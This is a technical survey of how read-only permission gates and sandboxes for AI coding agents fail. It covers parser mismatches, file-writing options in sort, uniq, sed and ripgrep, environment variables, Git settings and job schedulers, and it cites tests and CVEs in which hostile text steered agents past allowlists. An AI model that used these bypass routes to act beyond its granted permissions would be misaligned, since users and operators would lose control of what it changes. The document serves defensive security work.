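Even a better copy of the shell's parser has to keep up with every version of every shell that users run. Sassaman and colleagues are sceptical of any monitor that reproduces the computation it is meant to guard. They think it replaces the problem of validating an input with that of proving two computations equivalent, which may be no easier. When several products share a parser, one mistake can also affect them all at once, as tree-sitter-bash shows.

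A gate could use the shell's own parser, which would be better than copying it. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a tool that checks database queries with the database's own parsing code, so the check and the database parse each query the same way. But Dejector works only with the exact revision of the parser it uses. A shell gate built this way would have the same limitation, and it would still need to handle expansion.

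Alternatively, the gate can accept only a small, simple part of the shell language and prompt the user about everything else, as Codex's rules do. Accepting fewer features leaves fewer ways for the gate to interpret a command differently from the shell, but users get more prompts. Li's ShellPlan runs the commands it has parsed and never passes the text to a shell, so no second parser can interpret it differently.

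So the first premise fails for many current products, but vendors can fix this. In a statement that the security company HiddenLayer (2025) published with an advisory, Cursor's developers called their allowlist "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended Cursor's sandbox instead. Until vendors fix the problem, any allowlist with it deserves about the same trust.

Even a perfect parser would identify only which programs will start and with which arguments, not what those programs do. Li's early prototype of ShellPlan had a strict parser but no rules about the arguments of individual programs, and it allowed 32 of 55 commands in which permitted programs did something the read-only policy forbids.

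## Whether inspection programs only inspect

The second premise is that a program on the list only reads, whatever its arguments. This is false for `sort`. It normally prints lines of text in order, but its arguments can also make it overwrite an existing file or start another program to help with a large job.

### Output files, helpers and small languages

Some inspection programs accept the name of a file to write to, though most leave that to shell redirection. The shell empties the output file before the program starts, so redirecting the output of `sort` to its own input file would lose the text. `sort`'s output option avoids this because the program normally reads all its input before it opens the output file. Proulx (2014), answering a question on a mailing list, called sorting a file in place this way "traditional Unix sort behavior", but the manual page for GNU `sort` warns that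 a crash partway through can lose data.

`uniq`, which removes adjacent repeated lines, can write to a file without any option. In POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, its first file name is the input and an optional second one is the output, according to *uniq(1p)*. A gate that only searches the command for dangerous options will miss this write, because it differs from a read only by the extra file name. Git's commands for showing changes and past commits can also write their output to a file.

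Other programs, such as `sort`, can start a helper program. `sort` gained this ability as a way to compress its temporary files, which hold the sorted pieces of a file too large for memory until `sort` merges them. A user asked the developers for this compression in January 2007. Hipschman (2007), in the thread *feature request: gzip/bzip support for sort*, contributed a patch with compression built in. Eggert (2007) suggested letting the user name any compression program instead, partly because that program could run on a second processor while `sort` used the first.

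Another developer, Jim Meyering, wanted to document only two compressors, so that `sort` could later use library code and stop launching other programs. Eggert replied that faster compressors kept appearing and that robustness "should be up to the user". GNU's `sort` now accepts any program that compresses and decompresses in the expected way. The two were arguing about speed and reliability, but Meyering's plan would also have made `sort` much easier to approve as a read-only command.

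The search program ripgrep can run a preprocessor on files before searching them. *ripgrep (rg)* on Docs.rs lists PDF text extraction, decompression and decryption among the uses. When a preprocessor is set, ripgrep starts a process for every file it searches, according to Debian's copy of the manual. One approved search of a large project could therefore start thousands of processes that the gate never checked.

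The third class is text tools with a small built-in language. `sed` edits text from files according to a script and prints the result, as *sed(1p)* describes. Developers often use it just to print a few lines from the middle of a file, but in the GNU version a script can also read and write other files and execute commands. The gate receives the whole script as a single word, so it has to parse sed's language as well as the shell's to determine what the script will do.

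Galaxy, a web platform for bioinformatics, let users supply `sed` scripts to run on a file. Gordon (2016) wrote to a GNU mailing list to propose a mode in which `sed` rejects any script containing commands that read files, write files or execute programs, without running any of it. The `sed` manual that Arch Linux publishes now documents this mode. The mode makes scripts much safer, but `sed` can still edit its input file in place, so an agent's permission gate has to check for that separately.

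These features give a person at an ordinary shell no new power, because someone who can run `sort` there can also run a compressor or overwrite a file directly. The developers therefore had little reason to treat them as dangerous. The features allow privilege escalation only when someone permits `sort` but forbids those other actions.

Agents still commonly use lists of program names. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that runs 13 commands without a permission prompt by default. They include ripgrep and `git branch`, which lists branches or creates one depending on its arguments. The harness doesn't track which files a shell command changes, and it instructs the model to check with Git afterwards.

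### What eight gates allowed

Li tested whether inspection programs only inspect, using 55 cases taken from the programs' manual pages. In each case, a program on the read-only allowlist had arguments or settings that made it write a file or start another program. All eight gates allowed some of these cases.

| Product | Allowed, of 55 | Allowed among the 18 that execute a command |
|---|---|---|
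| Qwen Code | 47 | 12 |
| Cline | 44 | 16 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 10 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 10 |
| Codex | 39 | 8 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 7 |
| Continue | 9 | Not recorded |

Good parsing made little difference here. Codex allowed 3.0% of the cases built from unusual shell syntax but 71% of the cases in this section. Its rules match the opening words of a command, and in these cases those are exactly the words the user permitted.

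Mistral Vibe's 15 hand-written checks and its path check helped, but Mistral Vibe still allowed 20 cases, including some that used `sed` scripts or ripgrep's preprocessor. The path check stopped `uniq` from writing outside the project but missed a path inside a `sed` script. Continue allowed few cases, but it also referred 384 of 564 read-only steps to the user when Li replayed recorded agent sessions.

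For the test, Li configured the products to permit the same programs, as far as each product's rules allowed, so a user who permits fewer programs would be less exposed. As with the syntax cases, the percentages don't measure how often an agent would use these features on its own.

In the recorded sessions, Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each approved between 342 and 353 steps under the read-only policy. Apart from refreshes of Git's index, each approved four steps that changed something, all in-place edits with `sed`. No attacker was involved. Agents use `sed` as an editor, much as developers do, and a deny rule for in-place editing would have stopped all four edits.

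Li also had two models run prepared commands in the complete products. In Codex and Roo Code, a permitted `sed` command started a shell, which ran a program that the user's rules did not let the agent run without asking. A rule about a program's name therefore applies only when the gate recognizes that name as a command. Qwen Code did better in one case, where it blocked `sort` from writing a file because it treats some shell commands as file edits and the user had forbidden edits.

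### Tests and builds run the project's code

Test runners and build tools are meant to run the project's code. A test runner loads files from the project and executes them. A build tool follows recipes in the project's files, which can contain almost any command. Checking the command's options can't make these programs read-only, because their instructions are in the files. If the agent can edit those files, permission to run the tests lets it run anything the user's account can run.

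To measure the effect with ShellPlan, Li added the Python test runner pytest and a file-comparison program to the read-only list for one test on the recorded sessions. ShellPlan then admitted 398 steps. Not counting index refreshes, 44 of these broke the read-only policy, and all 44 were pytest runs. Under the same policy, Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each had 46 to 48 violations in about 400 approved steps.

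Some of those changes were probably just harmless cached results. But the gate has to allow or block the command before the tests run, and the command looks the same whether a test writes a cache or deletes a folder. ShellPlan's formal guarantee excludes test and build tools for this reason. Adding a test runner to a read-only list changes the policy to one that permits writes, even if the list is still labeled read-only.

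A compiler can expose a protected file's contents without changing anything. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines a setup intended to keep some of a project's source files from a coding agent while still letting it build the software. Neither the permission rules nor the sandbox covered five ways of reading the files. In one, a permitted build target ran a recipe that read them. In another, the compiler output a protected file's contents instead of compiling it. Removing the compiler's read access wasn't an option because the build needs it.

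One alternative is to judge a command by its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents CAPER, which snapshots the agent's container and then runs the proposed command in it. CAPER traces what the command does and holds back its output while an approver decides whether the user's task permits those effects. If the approver rejects the command, CAPER discards the changed container, starts a new one from the snapshot and tells the agent why.

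This works well for tests, because the approver can see whether the run wrote a cache or deleted a folder. CAPER can't undo a change on another machine, so it disables outbound network access and only reports attempted connections. A build that has to download packages would presumably fail. The approver also has to recognize when a harmless-looking new file could cause damage later.

### Restricted shells and sudo

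System administrators faced the same problem decades ago, when they wanted to let people run only a few commands on a shared machine. One approach was the restricted shell, which stops its user from changing folder, changing where the shell looks for programs, or redirecting output. The Bourne shell in Version 7 Unix, released in 1979, had an undocumented restricted mode. According to O'Reilly's *Restricted Shells*, people rarely use such shells because they are difficult to set up correctly.

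GNU's Bash manual describes restricted mode as "only one component of a useful restricted environment". The administrator also has to limit the user to a few verified commands, start the session in a folder the user can't write to, remove variables that change how programs behave, and prevent the shell from running scripts. Restricted Bash runs each script in a new shell with the restrictions turned off. Programs with a shell escape, a feature that starts a shell from inside the program, are a particular danger. The manual recommends jails, zones or containers as more secure.

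Administrators also use `sudo`, which runs a command with another account's rights, usually the administrator's. A `sudo` rule might let an operator view log files with a pager, a program that displays text one screen at a time. Many pagers have a shell escape, which would give the operator a shell with full administrator rights. According to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a program that `sudo` has started "is free to do whatever it pleases".

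The manual gives four approaches:

- **Restriction** means permitting only programs without shell escapes. So many programs have them that the manual calls this often unworkable.
- **Interception** makes `sudo` check each new program against its rules before that program starts. It can't check commands built into a shell, or stop a shell from reading and writing sensitive files.
- **Logging** records the additional programs, but doesn't stop them.
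- **An execution limit**, called noexec, stops a program from starting any others. On Linux, `sudo` now enforces it with a filter in the operating system's kernel.

The execution limit would stop `sort` from starting a compressor and `sed` from starting a shell, but both could still write files. The manual warns that restricting shell escapes "is not a panacea" because programs running as administrator can still change or overwrite files. A read-only agent needs protection against commands that write files as well as commands that start other programs.

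Lucas (2013), in *Question on noexec vs pagers & shell escapes*, pointed out that if the limit on starting other programs applies only to named pagers, a user who can run everything else can escape it by copying a pager under a new name. Lucas asked whether the only safe way was to apply the limit to every program except those listed as allowed to start others.

Preventing programs from starting other programs would be safer, but some have good reasons to do so. In *SUDO & noexec*, another thread on the `sudo` mailing list, an administrator asked how to block interactive shells while allowing other programs. The reply was that `sudo` couldn't do that yet, because it would have to check its rules every time a program tried to start another. Its interception feature now does roughly this. Coding agents have the same problem, because a ban on child processes would be reasonable for a search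 but would break most builds.

### Forbidding dangerous options or permitting safe ones

A gate that checks arguments can reject commands that use any option on a list of dangerous ones, or allow only commands whose options are all on a list of safe ones. For the first kind of gate to be safe, its list must include every dangerous option the program has. For the second, the list must include no dangerous options, but it can omit any number of safe ones.

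As programs gain features, a list of dangerous options becomes less safe, while a list of safe options only becomes more annoying to use. For example, a list of dangerous `sort` options written in 2006 would have missed the compression helper that developers discussed the following year, whereas a list of safe options from 2006 would have made the gate require approval for it.

Denylists can also grow quickly without becoming complete. In the project with protected source files, each permission rule named one command and one target, and successive additions raised the number of command names from 10 to 145. The `sudo` manual describes rules that permit everything except certain commands as "advisory at best".

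Some agents still rely on such lists. *FailureMem* (2026) describes a research agent for repairing software whose shell is meant to be "strictly read-only". Its harness checks each command against a blacklist, but permits `sort`, `find` and read-only uses of `sed` and `awk`. Since `awk` is a programming language that can write files and start programs, the check has to catch every way an `awk` program could do either.

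Permitting only the safe forms of a command requires a specification for each program, because a simple text pattern isn't enough. The `sudo` manual gives the example of a wildcard rule meant to let an operator read certain log files. The wildcard matches spaces, so the operator can add a second file name and read the system's password file too. A rule that lets a coding agent run a command followed by any other words has the same weakness.

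An adequate specification has to cover at least the following:

- **Options and their values.** The gate has to know which options take a value. Otherwise it may mistake an output file for an input file, or an option for ordinary text.
- **Alternative spellings.** Many programs let users combine one-letter options or shorten long ones, so the gate must recognize every form that the program accepts.
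- **The number and role of file names.** `uniq` is a read with one file name and a write with two.
- **Embedded languages.** The gate has to parse the script itself or use a restricted mode such as the one in `sed`.
- **The final arguments.** The gate also has to check the words that result from expansion.

Even the order in which a program accepts its arguments can depend on the machine. GNU `sort` normally accepts its output option after the input file, but on newer systems an environment variable can disable this.

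Adding specifications improved ShellPlan's results in Li's test. The early version, which had none, allowed 32 of the 55 cases, while the finished version, which has them for 20 core programs, allowed no cases. Li then tested 1,213 options to see whether the specifications matched the real programs on which options take the next word as their value. The first round found nine mismatches and the last found none. That test covered only option parsing in specific versions of the programs, such as GNU coreutils 9.4. Someone still has to judge whether each permitted option is harmless, and check again when the programs change.

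Relying on specifications also leads to more prompts, because the gate refers every unlisted program or option to the user. In the recorded sessions, ShellPlan referred 221 harmless reads to the user, 68 of them because of `nl`, which prints a file with line numbers. Writing a specification for `nl` would remove most of those 68. Vendors could share such specifications, but this would carry the same risk as sharing a parser.

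For some programs, even a complete list of safe options isn't enough. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets four conditions for treating a Git status or history command as read-only:

1. No option points Git to a different folder or configuration.
2. The same command line doesn't change folder.
3. The command line doesn't first create files of the kind that Git uses for its own records.
4. Neither the current folder nor any folder above it contains a bare repository, which is a set of Git's records without the usual working files, or a link to records that nobody has verified.

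Only the first of these concerns Git's own options. The others are there because a project's files can make Git run a program even when every word of the command is harmless.

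## Environment variables and configuration files

Environment variables and configuration files can change what a program does even when the command stays the same. For example, `git status` may save a refreshed index, but Git's manual describes an environment variable that prevents this. The gate receives `git status` whether or not that variable is set.

That variable makes the command safer, and a harness could sensibly set it for every Git command an agent runs. Other variables and settings can make a harmless-looking command write a file or start another program, so the third premise, that a program's surroundings do not alter what it does, does not hold in general. Whether that matters for a particular agent depends on who can change those surroundings.

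### What a program inherits

When a shell starts a program, it passes on the words of the command, along with its environment variables and working directory, which are not in the command string. The shell usually inherits both from the harness, which inherited them from the terminal or editor where the user started it. The program may also read configuration files for the whole machine, the user or the current project, and their contents are not in the command string either.

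Even the working directory can matter, because some programs read settings from it. The Linux performance tool perf used to do this, as Nieder pointed out on Git's mailing list in October 2017. Anyone who could put a settings file in a folder could therefore influence perf for everyone who ran it there. By 2017, perf read only the user's settings and system-wide settings.

### Finding the program and its libraries

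When a command calls `sort`, the shell searches the folders listed in the `PATH` environment variable and runs the first program it finds with that name. If someone changes the list, or puts another program called `sort` in an earlier folder, the approved command can start the wrong program.

The usual defence is to give the program's absolute path, its full location on the disk. According to the `sudo` manual published by Arch Linux, rules that name a particular program must do this. A rule can also include a cryptographic digest of the file, so that the rule stops matching if someone replaces the program.

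Absolute paths suit coding agents less well, because models normally write short names, as developers do. Li's ShellPlan accepts short names, but it looks up the program's location and refuses to run anything inside the project. This blocks a program planted among the project's files, but not a bad program elsewhere on the search path. An absolute path also fixes the location of only the first program. If that program starts another by its short name, it uses the inherited search path, so the harness should set that path as well.

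Even when the shell runs the intended program, that program can load unintended code. Most Linux programs use shared libraries, which are files of code that many programs can use. The dynamic loader finds and loads these libraries before the program starts its own work. According to Linux man-pages' *ld.so(8)*, the environment variable `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` adds folders that the loader searches before the standard ones. Another variable, `LD_PRELOAD`, lists libraries to load before all others, which can replace individual functions the program uses.

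An attacker who controls either variable could run code inside an approved program while the program's absolute path and digest remain correct. Some other loader variables make the loader write debugging or profiling records to a file, which could violate a guarantee of no lasting change even if no foreign code is loaded.

The loader has a defence called secure-execution mode, in which it ignores or restricts these variables. It also removes more than 20 variables from the environment so that the program never receives them. Linux man-pages give three reasons for the mode to turn on:

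- The process is running with a different user or group identity from that of the person who started it.
- An ordinary user has started a program whose file gives it extra system privileges.
- A Linux security module, an add-on that enforces extra rules in the kernel, has asked for the mode.

An agent's search or sort command normally meets none of these conditions, because it runs under the user's account with ordinary rights. Secure-execution mode protects accounts from one another, so it doesn't provide the boundary within a single account that a read-only agent needs.

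### Variables that choose a helper

Many programs use environment variables to determine which helper programs they run. Git, for instance, can use them to select the pager that displays long output and the editor that opens commit messages. Setting a variable can therefore have the same effect as passing an option that starts a helper program, even if the gate checks every option on the command line.

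The same problem arises in `visudo`, the program administrators use to edit `sudo`'s rules. A manual from Sudo (2005) describes a setting that lets users choose the editor through an environment variable. It warns that a user could then run any command as the administrator without being logged. As a safer alternative, the administrator can list the acceptable editors, and `visudo` will use the variable only if it names one of them.

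Variables can also be a risk when they don't name a program. Li's test cases include commands that set a variable to make Git record a trace or to give ripgrep a different configuration file. If a trace variable contains an absolute path, Git appends the trace to the file at that path, so even a command that shows the project's history can write outside the project.

A denylist of dangerous variables would be hard to complete, since every program can define its own. According to the Arch Linux `sudo` manual, blocking all of them is impossible. By default, `sudo` instead gives each command a new, minimal environment. It sets basic values such as the home folder and account name, and keeps other variables only if its rules permit them. It keeps a variable whose value Bash might interpret as a function only if a rule matches both the name and the value.

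If an administrator turns this reset off, `sudo` passes on every variable except those it is configured to remove and those that fail a check. It still doesn't pass on the loader variables, because the loader removes them before `sudo` starts.

A harness could build a clean environment for each command in much the same way. Some builds would break, since development tools often depend on environment variables to find compilers, package servers or the right version of a language. Users would have to add the variables their projects need.

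Li's ShellPlan restricts only the variables that a command sets for itself. A command may set variables for language, time zone and display, but ShellPlan refers it to the user if it sets any others. ShellPlan passes inherited variables on unchanged, so that programs behave as they would under Bash. When Li connected ShellPlan to Codex, however, each command ran with a cleaned environment under a separate account with few rights, so that setup relied much less on the user's variables being harmless.

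### Settings in a repository

Git reads settings for the machine, the user and the repository. The repository's settings are in its hidden `.git` folder, and some of them name programs for Git to run, such as an editor or a program that reports which files have changed. The folder can also contain hooks.

This is deliberate. A document that Bjarmason answered on Git's mailing list in May 2022 calls running external code "a key extensibility feature".

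Git's main protection against hostile settings is that cloning a repository, the usual way to download one, doesn't copy its settings or hooks. According to Git's manual, it is therefore generally safe to clone a stranger's project and read its history. The manual warns against running Git commands in a project whose Git folder came from an untrusted source, such as a downloaded archive. By default, Git won't work in a repository that belongs to another user, but this check doesn't help with an archive, because the person who unpacks it owns the files.

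The manual recommends making a clean clone of such a repository before using it. Cloning still carries some risk, because a large amount of Git's code has to handle the untrusted original.

Cloning a project can still copy Git settings, because the project can contain a bare repository among its ordinary files. If someone then runs Git in the bare repository's folder, Git may use those settings. According to Git's documentation, a user setting makes Git ignore bare repositories unless the user names one explicitly, and people who don't work with them may benefit from it.

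Git's developers have also discussed limiting what a repository's settings can do. Nieder worried that in a shared network folder, a user with few rights might edit the settings and so run commands as a more privileged colleague. He proposed that Git accept only settings on a safe list from a repository. King agreed that this would be safer than a list of forbidden settings, but expected some innocent-looking setting to prove exploitable. He suggested that a safe mode could ignore nearly all repository settings, although some features would then stop working. In another message, brian m. carlson asked for a way to stop repository settings from running code at all, with exceptions for chosen repositories.

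ShellPlan puts Nieder's idea into practice. Before starting Git, it reads the settings of the repository and any repositories nested inside it. It runs the command only if every setting is on its allowlist, which leaves out hooks, filters and anything else known to start a program. It also stops other commands in the same pipeline from writing files or running unspecified programs while Git is working, since they might change the settings after the check.

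Li tested whether the 85 permitted settings were as harmless as they looked by tracing each one with nine Git subcommands. Git started no unexpected program in any of the 765 runs. This is good evidence against King's worry, at least for Git 2.43.0. But Li ran each setting only once with each subcommand, so the audit provides little evidence about combinations of settings or other values. Li had also found mistakes in an earlier version of ShellPlan, including one that let Git start a filter program from an extension for large files.

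### Who can set these values

Git trusts settings for the machine, for the user and on the command line, because an attacker who controls any of these can already do "plenty of harm without Git". An attacker can much more easily control a repository's own settings, so Git ignores any that would switch off the guard against bare repositories or add the repository to the list of trusted folders.

Git treats the command line as the user's own choice, but a coding agent's model writes its command lines, sometimes under the influence of hostile text. A harness should therefore treat settings and variables inside a proposed command as untrusted.

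Li treats the project's contents as hostile, even its links, scripts and Git records, and treats programs installed elsewhere on the machine as trusted.

| Where the value comes from | Who can set it | How ParseGap treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The session in which the user started the agent | The user and programs the user has run | Trusted |
| Settings for the machine or the user | The administrator or the user | Trusted |
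| The proposed command | The model, or someone whose text steers it | Untrusted |
| Files in the project | Anyone who contributed to it, and the agent if it can write there | Untrusted |
| An earlier command in the same shell | The model, or someone whose text steers it | Not tested |

A flaw in the code editor Cursor let earlier commands change what allowlisted commands did. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), versions before 2.3 let the agent run certain shell built-ins, commands that the shell carries out itself, even if they weren't on the user's allowlist. Hostile text could make the agent use them to set, change or remove environment variables that affected trusted commands. The gate could then approve a harmful command even though it parsed the command correctly and found it on the allowlist.

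GCVE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), a database entry published on 14 January, classifies the flaw as external control of a system or configuration setting. Cursor fixed it in version 2.3.

ParseGap would probably have missed this flaw, because it runs each test command in a new Bash process. Variables that a command sets disappear when its shell exits, but Roo Code uses the terminal's own shell, where they can last from one command to the next. Tests of a harness that keeps a shell open should include sequences of commands as well as single ones.

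Trusting inherited variables is reasonable for much the same reason that Git trusts the user's settings. Someone who can edit a developer's shell startup files can already do most of what an agent could do. But some development tools load variables from a project's files, and an agent started afterwards inherits values that a stranger may have written. Li's tests don't cover that case.

Trusted settings can also start programs that the user never meant the agent to run. ShellPlan's formal guarantee doesn't cover helper programs started by trusted configuration. For instance, if a developer has set Git to use a particular comparison tool, that tool may run even though it isn't on the agent's allowlist. The guarantee is still useful against an attacker who controls only the project. An administrator who wants no unapproved program to run would also need to give the agent clean user settings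 and environment variables.

### Trusting a project

Harnesses have configuration files too. A project can supply instructions for the model, definitions of extra tools and, in some products, permission settings. Many harnesses therefore prompt the user to confirm that they trust a project before loading these files.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, gave agents four programming tasks in projects with hostile content. They used the same model throughout, ran each task ten times per setting, and checked whether the attacker's intended effects had occurred. Across five harnesses, marking the project as untrusted cut the attacks' success rate from 75.3% to 40.3%.

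Part of that improvement came from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in all 40 runs with an untrusted project. This stopped every attack but also prevented any work. In the other four harnesses, the attacks' success rate fell from 75.8% to 50.4%, and the agents still passed every check on the tasks. The setting is worth using, but about half of the attacks' effects still occurred. Zhu and colleagues' attacks relied on poisoned instructions, tool descriptions and downloaded code, so the results are only indirect evidence about Git settings.

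Deciding whether to trust a project is also hard because even a colleague's project may contain agent files that a stranger wrote. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 such files from a survey of 10,008 public repositories. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and in three-quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations.

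Project trust also has to cover the harness's own actions. Li found that one agent checked the repository's status at startup, before the model's first turn, and that this check ran a program named in the repository's settings. The program ran outside the sandbox, even though the session was read-only and the project was marked as untrusted. The vendor had already added some protection against hooks, but it didn't cover this case.

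A command gate can't prevent this because the model never proposes a command for it to check. Li prevented it by stopping the start-up check from using the project's repository settings. Users who need to open an unfamiliar project can run the entire harness in a container or virtual machine, which also confines its start-up checks.

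## Job schedulers and other delayed execution

A job scheduler runs programs at a set time or after some event. Developers use schedulers for backups, nightly tests and routine clean-up. A scheduled job can start hours after an agent's session has ended, without the gate or the sandbox in place. Schedulers are therefore relevant to the fourth premise, that nothing left behind runs later with more authority.

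### What a scheduler runs, and under whose account

On Linux, cron runs recurring jobs. Each user can have a crontab, a table of commands and the times to run them, and cron checks the tables every minute. The `at` program runs commands once at a time the user chooses. Most Linux distributions also use systemd, a service manager that starts and supervises background programs, and its timers can run both recurring and one-time jobs. The macOS equivalent is launchd, which runs launch agents for a logged-in user and launch daemons for the whole machine.

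A user's cron job runs under the account that owns the crontab (Vixie, *crontab(5)*, 2012). Other schedulers normally run a user's own jobs under that user's account too, so a job gains no rights that the developer lacks. But the job can change any file the developer can, which a read-only agent shouldn't be able to do.

The gate checks a command only when the model proposes it. If that command submits a job, the gate checks the submission but doesn't check the job's own commands when they run. The gate may never receive those commands, because `at` can read them from a file, according to Arch Linux's *AT(1)*.

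The job also escapes the agent's sandbox, because the scheduler that starts the job was already running outside it. *systemd-run(1)*, the manual page for a tool that hands commands to systemd, describes such a job as having a "clean and detached execution environment" with the service manager as its parent. The sandbox still applies to a background process that the agent leaves running, because that process descends from the agent's shell.

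Even kernel-enforced labels may not carry over to a scheduled job. SELinux, a Linux security module, gives each running program a label that determines what the program can access. By default, a cron job gets the standard label of the user who created the crontab, so a stricter label on the agent's process wouldn't apply to the job.

A job scheduled with `at` keeps the working folder and most of the environment variables from when it was submitted, so a variable that an agent changed in the afternoon can affect a job that runs at night. cron sets up basic environment variables itself. `at` does drop the variables that make the dynamic loader load extra libraries, because `at` is a setuid program, which runs with the rights of the account that owns it.

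### When a scheduler widens an agent's permissions

A scheduler can give an agent more than its permissions allow if the agent can do any of the following:

- submit a job
- change the definition of a job
- change a file that an existing job runs

An agent that is allowed to edit project files may not need access to the scheduler to have commands run later. For example, if a developer's nightly job runs a test script from the project folder, the agent can change what the job does by editing that script.

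A sensible list of inspection programs wouldn't include a tool that can submit jobs, but someone might add one so that the agent can look at existing jobs. The `crontab` command, for example, can display, replace or delete a user's crontab, so a rule that allows the command by name allows all three.

If the operating system strictly enforces a ban on writes, the agent can't change job definitions or the scripts that jobs run, because both are files. It may still be able to submit a new job, depending on the scheduler. cron and `at` store submitted jobs in protected folders, and their tools need extra rights to write there. Some sandboxes remove those rights. For example, bubblewrap, a tool for building Linux sandboxes, uses a kernel setting that stops setuid programs from gaining them. With systemd, however, a program can submit a job by sending a message to a service that is already running.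 The ban doesn't block this, because the program doesn't have to write to any file.

nono, a sandbox for AI agents, had this weakness. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47128 Detail* (2026), versions before 0.55.0 let sandboxed programs connect to local sockets, the channels that programs on one machine use to exchange messages. One socket led to the user's own systemd service, which could run commands outside the sandbox. The service was a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47128* (2026) describes the threat as coding tools such as Aider, Claude Code and OpenCode running with permission to use the shell.

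Version 0.55.0 fixes the flaw. The bubblewrap documentation warns about the same danger and recommends a proxy that filters messages if a sandboxed program needs access to the message bus. Anyone choosing a sandbox should therefore check which local services programs can reach from inside it, as well as which files.

An incomplete search of public advisories in early December 2026 found none involving both an agent's read-only mode and cron, `at`, systemd timers or macOS launch agents. This may partly reflect how people classify flaws. If a parser fault let an agent submit a job, the advisory would probably describe the fault rather than the scheduler, since the agent could have used the same fault to run other commands. The risk from schedulers follows from how they work, but there is little public evidence that it has caused harm through a read-only mode.

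### Restricting who can schedule jobs

cron can have an allow list and a deny list of accounts. As Vixie and Dean explain in *crontab(1)* (2019), only accounts on the allow list can use the crontab tool if that list exists. If only the deny list exists, every account not on it can use the tool. If neither exists, only the administrator can. `at` also has an allow list and a deny list.

The cron allow and deny lists control only who can use the crontab tool, so jobs that a user has already set up keep running until someone removes the crontab. If the user running the tool can't read a list, the tool treats that list as missing. An administrator who makes the allow list private could therefore leave the more permissive deny list in effect.

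A bigger problem is that the lists name accounts, and an agent normally uses the developer's. Blocking that account would also stop the developer from scheduling jobs. The lists are more useful if the agent has its own account, as it did when Li connected ShellPlan to Codex.

File permissions have the same limitation. By default, the cron that Vixie describes requires that only the owner of a crontab can write to it. Debian's *CRON(8)* adds that files defining system-wide jobs must belong to the administrator and that no other account can have write access to them. These rules protect jobs that run with administrator's rights from an agent running under an ordinary account, but they don't protect a script in the developer's own folder, because the agent's commands run as the script's owner.

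MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, recommends several restrictions on scheduling, including running Windows tasks under the account of the person who created them instead of the highly privileged system account, and allowing only administrators to schedule tasks on remote machines. These are good precautions against an attacker who wants administrator rights or access to another machine, but a job that runs on the developer's machine under the developer's account would comply with both.

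Administrators can also limit the damage an existing job could do. With systemd, they can run a job under a chosen account and make one folder the root of its file system. A nightly test run can then have fewer rights than the developer, and if an agent alters the test script, the altered script gets only those rights.

An environment with no scheduler avoids most of these problems. A container can omit cron and `at` and have no connection to the host's service manager. An agent could still leave a process waiting in the background, and MITRE ATT&CK recommends watching containers for loops that run unfamiliar scripts. But that process stays inside the container and ends when the container stops.

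### Noticing a new job

Schedulers leave records that an operator can check. Debian's cron logs the start of every job by default and mails any output to the crontab's owner, so a silent job produces no mail. The version of cron that Vixie and Dean describe also saves a backup of the old crontab when someone edits or deletes it. Users can list their pending `at` jobs, and an administrator can list everyone's.

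systemd shows scheduled jobs in its list of units, the services, timers and other things it manages. By default it unloads a temporary job as soon as the job finishes successfully, so an operator who checks the next morning may need the system log instead.

MITRE ATT&CK recommends looking for a change to a scheduled job followed by the launch of the job's program. On Linux, the signs are new or modified cron jobs and timers that run under unusual accounts or at unusual intervals. On macOS, they are changes to the definition files of launch agents or daemons, followed by the launch of the associated program. For Windows, MITRE ATT&CK's *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of Scheduled Task/Job Abuse* (2025) combines records of new tasks with records of new processes and modified files.

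An agent's job would run under the developer's account, so a search for unusual accounts would probably miss it. A cruder but more reliable check would be to save the list of jobs before a session and compare it with the list afterwards. The comparison should cover every scheduler on the machine, because people can schedule jobs in "many different and sometimes creative ways", according to *Scheduled Job Analysis* in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences. A list of jobs also won't reveal a change to a script that an old job runs, so operators need to monitor those scripts separately.

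### Hooks and editor tasks

systemd can start a job when a file changes or a connection arrives, and many development tools run programs after events too. Git's hooks are one example. Some code editors store tasks in a project, such as the command that builds it, and run them when the developer asks or opens the folder.

An agent that can write a hook or a task doesn't need permission to run it, because the developer may later run it in an ordinary terminal or editor with the account's full rights. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research that the company Pillar Security published in July 2026, in which agents stayed in their sandboxes but wrote files that trusted programs outside later ran.

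A complete ban on writes prevents this, but an agent that edits code has to write somewhere. Vendors can protect the files that tools run automatically, as Codex does with the Git folder, but not every script and build file, because the user may have asked the agent to change those.

The developer can review the agent's changes before running anything, but a harmful line may be hard to spot in a large change. Running the project's tests and builds in a sandbox as well would limit the damage from a line the developer missed.

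### Agents with their own schedulers

Claude Code and Codex can now schedule work for themselves. When a scheduled task comes due, the harness gives the model a saved prompt, so the harness can check the resulting commands. The task may run with different permissions from the session that created it.

| Feature | Where it runs | Permissions during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, task within a session | In that session | The session's |
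| Claude Code, desktop task | On the user's computer | The task's own mode, plus the user's saved allow rules |
| Claude Code, cloud task | On Anthropic's servers, or the organization's own | Normally auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions |
| Codex automation (May 2026) | In a local project or a separate working copy | The user's default sandbox, normally with no approval prompts |

Tasks scheduled within a Claude Code session carry the least risk of widening the session's permissions. According to Anthropic's *Schedule tasks on the web*, they inherit the session's permission prompts. Anthropic says they run only between the user's turns and stop when the session exits, although some return if the user resumes it. Recurring tasks expire after seven days, and users can turn the scheduler off.

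Anthropic says users can ask Claude to create or edit a desktop task in any desktop session, and that each task starts a new session with its own permission mode. Restrictions on the session that created a task therefore don't automatically apply when the task runs. Anyone who relies on a restricted desktop session should test whether it can create or change a task with wider permissions.

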